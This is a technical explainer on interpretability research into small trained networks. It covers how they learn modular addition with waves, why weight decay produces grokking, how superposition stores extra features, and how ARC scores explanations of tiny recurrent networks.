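The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so the final weights can store them. The left-hand side is a cosine that reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up these cosines for several frequencies, and the totals are its logits.

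Take 5 + 4 mod 7, which is 2. For k = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for the number 4. The new cosine is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the new sine is (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the cosine and sine for the number 2. Comparing this point with each possible answer, at all three available frequencies, gives:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
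|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3. With all three frequencies, it scores 3.5 higher than every wrong answer, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is further away on another.

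The extra frequencies matter more when p is large. For p = 113, a single frequency separates the right answer from the next-best answer by about 0.0015, so a little noise could change the result. The main network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these had equal weight, the gap would be about 2.4.

### How Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm

The analysis began with the Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. Random embeddings would contain all 56 frequencies in similar amounts. The trained embeddings had significant strength at only six, and the later parts of the network used five of these. Most neurons also specialised, with a single-frequency formula explaining more than 85% of the variation in output for 433 of the 512.

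Next, the researchers replaced parts of the network with formulas. Replacing the 433 neurons raised the loss by 3% and didn't change accuracy. They also replaced the logits with a sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), fitting only the strength of each. This formula, with five frequencies and five strengths, explained 95% of the variation in the network's roughly 1.4 million logits (113 for each of 12,769 input pairs). The test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part that the formula left out was mostly noise.

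They also tested whether the network needed anything besides the five frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting only the ten combinations of neuron outputs that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

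This mechanism is legible in the sense used here, because a short description predicts the outputs and the effects of interventions. Some parts are untidy. The formulas didn't fit 79 of the neurons well, and two of the four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) mainly amplify the embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept the embeddings so small that the network needed to amplify them.

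They repeated the analysis on networks with different random starting weights, two layers instead of one, other values of p, or other amounts of training data. Every network that trained with weight decay and generalised correctly used some version of the same algorithm. The frequencies and the number of them varied from run to run.

### How weight decay replaces memorisation

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could measure how it developed. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies from the logits and checked how much worse the network did on its training examples. A network that has only memorised the examples shouldn't depend on these particular frequencies.

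Removing them made little difference for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400, removing them hurt performance more and more, even though the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. So the algorithm was forming for about 8,000 passes before test accuracy improved. Over the next few thousand passes, the test loss suddenly dropped, and the sum of the squared weights fell sharply as the network lost what remained of the memorised solution. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports similar timing in five networks with p = 31, where the circuit became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay, not afterwards.

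The usual explanation is that a network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, whereas the rotation algorithm needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay favours whichever solution achieves a given training loss with smaller weights, so more data should favour the rotation algorithm. This fits the results Nanda and colleagues got when they varied the amount of data. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised right away, while those trained on only 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 passes. With p = 53, there were only about 840 training pairs, and the network generalised only when the researchers made weight decay five times as strong.

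According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023 by using it to predict a new effect, "ungrokking", which they then observed. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on a much smaller set of examples.

Without weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' network never generalised, and they found no sign of the rotation algorithm. Dropout, another way of discouraging complicated solutions, also led to grokking at some settings. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, instead of their squares, never did. The researchers suggest that this penalty favours networks that use few neurons, while the rotation algorithm spreads each wave over many.

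The dropout networks were also harder to describe. At the lightest dropout setting, they used eight or nine frequencies, and the cosine formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variation in their logits. Networks trained by two different methods can therefore both get over 99% of answers right but differ in how well a simple formula describes them.

Stronger weight decay isn't always better. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes experiments by Manir and Rupa in which too little weight decay left test accuracy low, and too much prevented the network from forming a useful representation. The effect also depends on the optimiser. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), stronger decay clearly sped up grokking with AdamW and Muon but not with Adam.

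After a network has generalised, weight decay can keep compressing it into a form that is harder for people to read, with little gain in accuracy. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a network trained on strings of nested brackets, which has to track the nesting depth, or how many brackets are open. When the experimenters switched off weight decay after grokking and continued training, accuracy fell by only 0.009. A simple weighted sum of the network's internal values then accounted for 99% of the variation in nesting depth, compared with 85% when weight decay stayed on.

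### Why the solution consists of waves

Weight decay explains why the network stops memorising, but many general solutions could have small weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why the network learns one that uses waves.

The margin of a network is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, measured on the input where this difference is smallest. Scaling up any network's weights increases its margin, so margins are usefully compared only between networks whose weights have the same total size. If training includes a very small penalty on weights, the best possible network is close to the one with the largest margin for the total size of its weights.

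Morwani and colleagues studied a simplified network with one layer of neurons that square their input. Each neuron has a weight u for every possible a, a weight v for every possible b, and a weight w for every possible answer c. It adds this amount to the logit for c:

(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

Expanding the square gives the term 2·u_a·v_b, which supplies the multiplication that the rotation algorithm needs. The researchers then split each set of weights into waves. At each frequency, a neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to the product of the strengths of its u, v and w waves, while the size of its weights depends on the sum of the squares of those strengths.

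This favours neurons that use a single frequency. If all three strengths equal x at one frequency, and the waves line up, the contribution is proportional to x³. Dividing the same weight budget equally between two frequencies reduces each strength to x/√2. The total contribution is proportional to 2(x/√2)³, or about 0.71x³, so the neuron loses about 29% of its effect.

Under the full theorem, every neuron in a network with the largest possible margin uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The theorem applies when the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, is trained on all possible pairs, and has a weight penalty suited to its squaring activation. In experiments with p = 71, each neuron in these networks used a single frequency almost exclusively. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, one frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the sum of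 a neuron's squared input weights.

Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that adds every pair correctly but has a smaller margin, and its weights are not concentrated on a few waves. Modular addition therefore has less orderly solutions too, and the penalty on weights helps explain why training produces a more orderly one, much as the connection cost did for Clune and colleagues' evolved networks.

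The theorem doesn't fully describe the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained. It predicts that all 56 frequencies will appear, but these networks used about five. It identifies the best network but doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it.

More recent work studies the training process. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show that the statistics of the modular addition table let gradient descent adjust each frequency almost independently of the others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares this process to a lottery in which the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself need not settle on a single frequency. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires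 hundreds of neurons when p = 113.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in a network's design can change how it adds numbers. They call the algorithm described so far the Clock. It has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, and attention makes this easy because it mixes its inputs in proportions that depend on those inputs. The researchers also trained networks whose attention mixed inputs in fixed proportions. These networks got every answer right too, using what the researchers call the Pizza algorithm.

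The Pizza also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle we want. To double it, the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logits from the two algorithms at a single frequency are:

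Clock = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is very small when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10.

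When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, it got only 32.8% of answers right. The full network uses several circles with different frequencies, and two inputs that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

This factor provides a clear test of which algorithm a network uses, similar to the test that separates the two XOR networks. The researchers took a network with fixed attention, isolated each of its three main circles in turn, and compared the logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

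They then varied the attention step gradually between fixed and normal. Networks mostly used the Pizza when attention was close to fixed and the Clock when it was close to normal, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. Wider networks switched to the Clock only when attention was closer to normal. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using one for some circles and the other for the rest.

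Zhong and colleagues' close analysis of one Pizza network also shows that a mechanism can be simple overall while its parts look disorderly. The network used 44 neurons for one of its circles. Their printed weights show no obvious pattern, yet the neurons' combined output closely follows a single wave, 8·cos(2t + 2). A person who inspected these neurons one at a time could easily conclude that there was no mechanism. As with the automata of Israeli and Goldenfeld, we can see the simple rule only by grouping the parts.

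Many of their other networks didn't seem to fit either algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% had clearly circular embeddings. With two, three or four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these for later study.

The figures may overstate the variety. The test for a circle was strict and used the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If two frequencies are about equally strong, such a direction can mix them, making two clean circles look like one complicated curve. Even so, Nanda and colleagues' result that every network uses the same algorithm held for a much narrower range of designs.

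### Other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Another is the set of all 120 ways to shuffle five cards. A network can learn to combine two shuffles, a and b, into the single shuffle c that has the same effect.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks solve all such tasks with one general method. As Morwani and colleagues summarise it, the network assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. For modular addition, these matrices rotate a circle. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b by the matrix that undoes c, and the logit for c is the sum of the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is largest when c is correct, because the three operations then cancel out.

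In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions but reached a different conclusion. They found circuits based on cosets, which are equal-sized classes that divide up a group. For example, we can sort the 120 shuffles into five classes of 24 according to where they move the top card. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the next moves the third card to the bottom, the combination moves the top card to the bottom, wherever the other cards go. With enough facts like this, a network can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying matrices.

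Morwani and colleagues proved that, in simplified networks with the largest margin, each neuron's weights come from a single family of these matrices, and their experiments on shuffles of five cards matched this result. The result describes what the weights contain but not how the network combines them, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. Apart from a constant, a function that records where one card goes also comes from a single family. Two teams could therefore find the same patterns in the weights and still infer different algorithms.

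### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of a single, more general procedure. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

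The researchers first expected networks to use this theorem directly whenever the modulus p had suitable factors. With a modulus of 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to numbers that are six apart, so it picks out a remainder after division by 6. The networks tended to use such frequencies, but they also used others that don't divide 66, and the neurons with those frequencies seemed to work in much the same way.

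The modulus 67 is prime, so the network has no exact classes to use. But a neuron with frequency 11 still responds almost equally to numbers six apart, with the response changing a little at each step. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers that activate such a neuron an approximate coset. Each group of neurons supports a set of possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the most support across all the groups.

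They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Under their assumptions, if we choose four frequencies at random for p = 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the correct answer scores more than 0.4 above every other answer. A modulus a thousand times larger needs only about ten frequencies. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks grew at a similarly slow rate.

To test the account, they trained networks with one to four layers on many moduli, including the Clock and Pizza designs. Simple waves closely fitted the first-layer neurons, and in a large share of the networks, replacing neurons with fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reaches a similar view mathematically. It shows that the Pizza's disc of midpoints is a flattened version of a doughnut-shaped surface that other networks use, on which a and b each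 have their own angle.

This is good evidence that networks trained on modular addition have something in common. But the shared description is less informative than the more specific one, which lets us predict that a Pizza network will be least certain about numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Whether we count one algorithm or several depends on which predictions we want to make.

McCracken and colleagues' proposal that networks will use exact or approximate cosets for every group is more speculative. They studied only modular addition, relied on Stander and colleagues for shuffles, and haven't tested the many other groups. They also found that a one-layer network uses all the available frequencies, as the margin theorem predicts, but only a handful once it has trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer, and they don't know why.

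### How much depends on the task

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for understanding a trained network because the task has an exact symmetry. Adding 1 to either input always moves the answer one place around the circle, and no number has a special role. Waves suit this symmetry because shifting a wave changes only its starting angle. Learning which objects clowns tend to hold is a task with no comparable symmetry.

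The symmetry of modular addition seems to strongly influence how networks arrange the answers. Neural collapse, a general theory of classifiers, predicts that a trained network will place its p possible answers at equal distances from one another, which takes p − 1 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition repeatedly arrange them in a circle instead, which takes only two dimensions.

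Even with the symmetry, training needed a penalty on large weights to find the rotation algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network had more than 200,000 weights and about 3,800 examples, so it could easily memorise them, and at first it did. The small automata of Bocchese and colleagues lacked the capacity to memorise, but this network had far more capacity than it needed and found a regularity because of the penalty.

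This partly supports Wolfram. His searches had no such penalty, and without one this network also kept a solution that only fitted its examples. But the result counts against his suggestion that we must give up performance to get systems we can understand, because the understandable solution got nearly all new pairs right, while the memorised one failed on most of them.

The modular addition network also shows how easily a person can miss a mechanism. Its weights look disorderly until we split them into waves, and Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to interpret even a one-layer network. They say it is unclear whether such methods will work on large models, or whether everything those models do has an explanation that people can understand. Researchers have since found language models that add using similar trigonometry, although nobody trained those models on a complete table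 of sums.

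## Toy networks that store more features than they have neurons

Researchers studying modular addition had a reason, from the mathematics of the task, to look for waves. For most tasks they have no such clue, so they usually start by checking what makes each neuron respond. This often works poorly in language models, because a neuron may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

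One possible cause is a shortage of space. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". A layer of m neurons outputs m numbers, so it can store at most m features if their directions are all at right angles to each other. *Superposition* means storing more than m features by using directions that aren't all at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to show when this happens.

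### Two features in one number

The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so each entry of WᵀW measures how much two directions overlap. The loss adds up Iᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all the features, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network is therefore trained to copy its input, which is difficult only because the input has to pass through the narrow layer.

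In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in a layer that holds one number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. If W = [1, −1], the layer holds x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the same two neurons as in the difference network for XOR.

| x₁, x₂ | Probability | Stored number | Rebuilt features | Squared error |
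|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.0475 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.0475 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network goes wrong only when both features are on, so the expected error is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005. If it instead stored the first feature perfectly and always output 0 for the second, the expected error would be 0.05, ten times as much. (Always guessing the second feature's average lowers this only to 0.0475.)

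The reduction in error depends on the ReLU. Without it, the best possible readout of the shared number recovers half of each feature's variation, and the total error is again 0.0475, the same as giving up one feature.

The advantage of sharing also depends on the features being rare. If each is on half the time, sharing and dropping both give an average loss of 0.5. The features' relative importance matters too. Suppose an error on the second feature counts I times as much as one on the first, and each feature is on with probability p. The average loss is (1 + I)p² for sharing, Ip for dropping the second feature, and p for dropping the first. For p = 0.05, sharing gives the lowest loss whenever I is between 1/19 and 19. For p = 0.4, the range shrinks to between 2/3 and 1.5.

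Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size at many combinations of sparsity and importance. The extra feature was either missing, stored in superposition, or given the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. They also calculated the loss for the setting of W that corresponds to each outcome, and these losses predicted a similar pattern. Tom McGrath of DeepMind repeated the experiment and exactly solved a version without the bias. He found another outcome that can occur when both features are common and important, in which both get a weight of about 0.71 and the network can't tell them apart.

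### Pentagons and other shapes

We can plot each feature's direction when the network has five features and only two dimensions. When features were common, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, four features formed two opposite pairs. At 90%, all five pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while the other pairs overlap by −0.81. An active feature therefore produces two positive false readings and two negative ones. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a negative bias can remove the positive ones. For example, if we lengthen each direction so that its overlap with itself is 1.45 and set the bias to −0.45, a feature with value 1 gives 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and its neighbours give 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. But a feature with value 0.3 would also give 0,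 which may be why the trained networks had only a slight bias.

To study larger cases, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction rescaled to length 1. The sum counts the feature's overlap with itself and with every other feature. In an opposite pair, this gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The fractions could have taken any value between 0 and 1, but they clustered around a few that correspond to regular shapes:

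| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A layer can contain many of these shapes at right angles to one another, so a feature in one shape doesn't interfere with the features in another. The arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would spread out.

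*Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a proof of why the features separate like this. It assumes that the fractions add up to the number of dimensions, meaning all the space is used, which is nearly true of trained networks. The features must then split into groups that don't interfere with one another, and each group must cover its own part of the space evenly.

Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI reproduced some of the main results. Redwood's team found that the boundaries between the outcomes looked quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues thought the shapes might be partly a quirk of their model, but were more confident that superposition would occur in real networks.

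### Hard-to-read neurons with a simple code

In this first model, we could rotate all the directions together without changing any output, so the individual numbers in the narrow layer have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to that layer. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is no longer interchangeable with a mixture of neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest loss.

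When features were on at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were on 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if ten features each have their own pair, each neuron responds to four unrelated features. Someone who looked at one neuron at a time would see no order in this, even though the code follows a simple rule of one pair per feature.

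The reason for the code is just as simple. Rare features seldom occur together, so letting them overlap causes less error than leaving some out. The neurons are hard to interpret because of this overlap, not because the search picked up whatever complexity was available, as Wolfram would expect. To understand them, we have to look at the right group of parts, as with the 44 disorderly neurons in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network.

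The overlaps also predict how the network fails. In the two-feature example, it will mistake "both on" for "both off". Elhage and colleagues used the overlaps in larger networks to predict behaviour that the loss had not measured, by calculating which small changes to the input would do the most damage. As superposition developed, networks became more than three times as vulnerable to changes a tenth the size of an average input. For very sparse features, these calculated attacks worked better than attacks found by gradient descent.

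Penalizing the activity of the narrow layer in these toy networks removes superposition, which makes individual neurons readable, but it increases the loss. This fits Wolfram's suggested trade-off better than modular addition did, although we can also understand some mechanisms that can't be read one neuron at a time.

Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition saves neurons, but networks are usually limited by computing time. If inactive neurons took no computing time, a network with a separate neuron for each feature might need no more of it than one that uses superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a partial test of this idea by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into more specialised ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. On logic tasks, this reduced the mixing of features and improved accuracy.

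### Storing features and computing with them

The networks described so far only had to copy their input. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. As in the Pizza algorithm, each absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, so 40 neurons should handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the networks handled more than 20 by sharing neurons between features.

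The researchers could trace how this worked in one network, though they did not explain a few of its weights. A neuron might, for example, have input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron outputs ½, which makes B's output correct at 1 and A's only ¼ too high. If A is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which gives the right output for A but wrongly gives 4 for B. A second neuron then subtracts enough from B's output to make the total negative, and the final ReLU turns it into zero.

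*Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the computation in such experiments is largely trivial. The narrow layer limits both storage and computation, so it is hard to tell which one the network has compressed.

Computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) compared the two for tasks such as reporting, for each of many chosen pairs of features, whether both are on. Doubling the width of a layer roughly squares the number of rare features it can store, but only about quadruples the number of such outputs it can compute. This is because the weights must specify which pair belongs to which output, and a layer of m neurons has only about m² weights to hold that information. The bound applies to a network design that must be able to produce the outputs in any order, so a single fixed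 task may need fewer neurons.

### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network that seemed to be a clear example of computation in superposition. It had 50 ReLU neurons and had to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 rare features. Its loss was lower than it would have been if the network had computed 50 of these outputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons.

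Bhagat and colleagues challenged this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network also had a residual connection, a path that carries the input around the neurons and adds it to their output. Because of how this path encoded the features, it leaked a little of each one into the outputs for the others. The neurons therefore had a slightly different target:

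y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The matrix M describes the leaks that the neurons had to correct. When the researchers removed M, the advantage disappeared, even in a network they had first trained with M. The neurons' weights also lined up with the 50 strongest directions in M. The network seems to have lowered its loss by correcting the leaks, which doesn't require sharing ReLUs. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs, and nobody has fully explained the trained network.

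Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the problem in 2026 without the leaks. Under the usual squared error, the network computed half the features and ignored the others. They then trained a network on the fourth power of the error instead. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½, but under the fourth power it adds as much as sixteen. The fourth power therefore penalizes ignoring a feature much more than getting many features slightly wrong. The new network handled all 100 features about equally well, although its outputs were typically about 19% too small.

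This time the researchers found a code that represented each feature with five to seven neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from a list of each feature's neurons and just three numbers for the sizes of the weights. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, while simpler baselines had losses 26 to 56 times as high.

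A trained network can therefore compute in superposition and still be understandable. But the low loss in the first experiment had looked like evidence for the same mechanism, and researchers had to examine the weights to find that it wasn't. The three papers share a senior author, so the researchers were partly correcting their own work. The choice of loss also made a large difference, as it did when Wolfram compared strict and loose targets.

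### Superposition in larger networks

Elhage and colleagues' model fits some observations of real networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers, which detect more complex and presumably rarer things, have a larger share of polysemantic neurons (neurons that respond to many features). The model also produces a mix of polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to one feature, as real layers often do.

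Superposition might explain why wider language models perform better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied toy networks with 1,000 features of different frequencies, using weight decay to control how many features shared the available space. When a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions spread out roughly evenly, and the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. If the loss comes mainly from these overlaps, doubling the width should halve the loss.

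Shi and colleagues report an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 from a fit to open language models, so doubling the width lowers the loss by about 47%. This is close to the prediction, but the comparison treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and measures overlaps only in the final layer, which scores possible next tokens. It doesn't show that overlaps cause most of the loss in the rest of the network. If they do, making a network wider would reduce the interference between features without giving each feature its own neuron.

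Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles. Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that neurons can also become polysemantic in networks with enough neurons for every feature, because two features happen to start out on the same neuron and training leaves them there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real network.

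The regular shapes have held up less well. The toy features were mostly independent, but real ones often occur together, as fur and ears do in photographs of animals. Elhage and colleagues had already found that this changes the geometry. Features that occur together tend to point at right angles to each other, or side by side if there isn't room, while features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions.

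*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies such correlations more closely and finds that overlap between related features can help the network rebuild them, so the overlap isn't always noise that the ReLU has to remove. The resulting toy networks arrange their features in clusters and rings, which look more like the structures researchers have reported in language models. Categories in language models can also form geometric shapes, but not the regular ones of the 2022 model. Shi and colleagues review other work that has found quantities that lie along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions, so not every feature is a single direction.

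It is also hard to find out which features a real network has. Elhage and colleagues knew the features in their toy networks because they had made the data. For language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity by combining a few directions at a time from a long list. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values, and these scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score therefore doesn't establish that the directions are the ones the language model uses.

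## Recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

Researchers can also test an explanation of a network without first agreeing on its features. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict what networks do from their weights, does this with mechanistic estimates of accuracy.

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases made up of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on four kinds of simple task. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest it has studied closely has 432 weights, and ARC does not yet fully understand it.

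### The task and the network

The three networks that ARC describes in detail take in a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and have to give the position of the second-largest. For 3, 5, 2, 4, the answer is the fourth position. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step and carries its neurons' values over from one step to the next. All the values h start at zero, and each new input x changes them as follows:

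new h = ReLU(W·h + u·x)

After the last input, the network calculates one score for each position and picks the highest:

scores = V·h

Here u contains one weight for each neuron, W contains one for each connection from a neuron to itself or another neuron, and V contains one for each neuron-position pair. A network with 16 neurons and 10 inputs therefore has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 weights and no biases. ARC trained the networks with a little weight decay and measured their accuracy on numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

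### Two ways to judge an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance. Some of these estimates are worthless. For example, if a network has to choose between ten positions, we can guess an accuracy of 10% without looking at its weights.

One way to judge an estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. Running the 432-weight network on 1,000 random sequences takes about three million multiplications and typically measures its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, if it gets suitable advice about the network's structure. A single estimate might be right by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights many times and averages the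 squared error over the resulting networks.

The other way is *surprise accounting*, which measures how much remains unexplained, in bits. A fact that had one chance in 2^k of being true by luck carries k bits of surprise. Finding that a weight is positive, when it could just as easily have been negative, adds one bit. The total is the surprise in everything we had to check for the explanation, plus any surprise left in the network's accuracy once we have the explanation.

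ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Roughly speaking, if one in 2^40 random settings of the weights would work as well as the trained one, training supplied 40 bits. An explanation with a much higher total relies on coincidences that training didn't need to produce, so it probably leaves out a reason why they occur together.

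### The network with 10 weights

The smallest of the three networks has two neurons and two inputs, x and then y, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. After analysing the trained network, ARC built a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Once both inputs are in, its neurons contain:

first neuron = ReLU(y − x)

second neuron = ReLU(x − y)

These are the same two neurons as in the difference network for XOR. If the first is on, x is smaller and the network picks the first position. If the second is on, it picks the second position.

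The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its recurrent weights aren't exactly 1 and −1. Suppose, for illustration, that the first neuron computes ReLU(y − 0.8x) and the second ReLU(1.2x − y) when x is positive. If x is 1, only the first neuron is on when y is above 1.2, and only the second is on when y is below 0.8, so the answer is right in both cases. When y is between 0.8 and 1.2, both are on, and the network compares their outputs. If it weights them equally, the difference is (y − 0.8x) − (1.2x − y) = 2(y − x), which changes sign at y = x because the two errors cancel.

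A negative x gives three more cases like these, with different weights, for a total of six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is a weighted difference between x and y. ARC checked each region. In the two where both neurons are on, the weights on x and y match to within about one part in 2,048.

This small mismatch accounts for the network's errors. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the fraction of the circle between the line x = y and the line where the network changes its answer. This is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Calculating the rate this way takes a handful of operations, while estimating it as accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of sequences.

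ARC's tally of the surprise is:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which input has the larger weight in the 4 regions with one neuron on | 4 |
| That the two inputs' weights match to 1 part in 2^11 in the other 2 regions | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy after these checks | about 0 |
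| **Total** | **about 40** |

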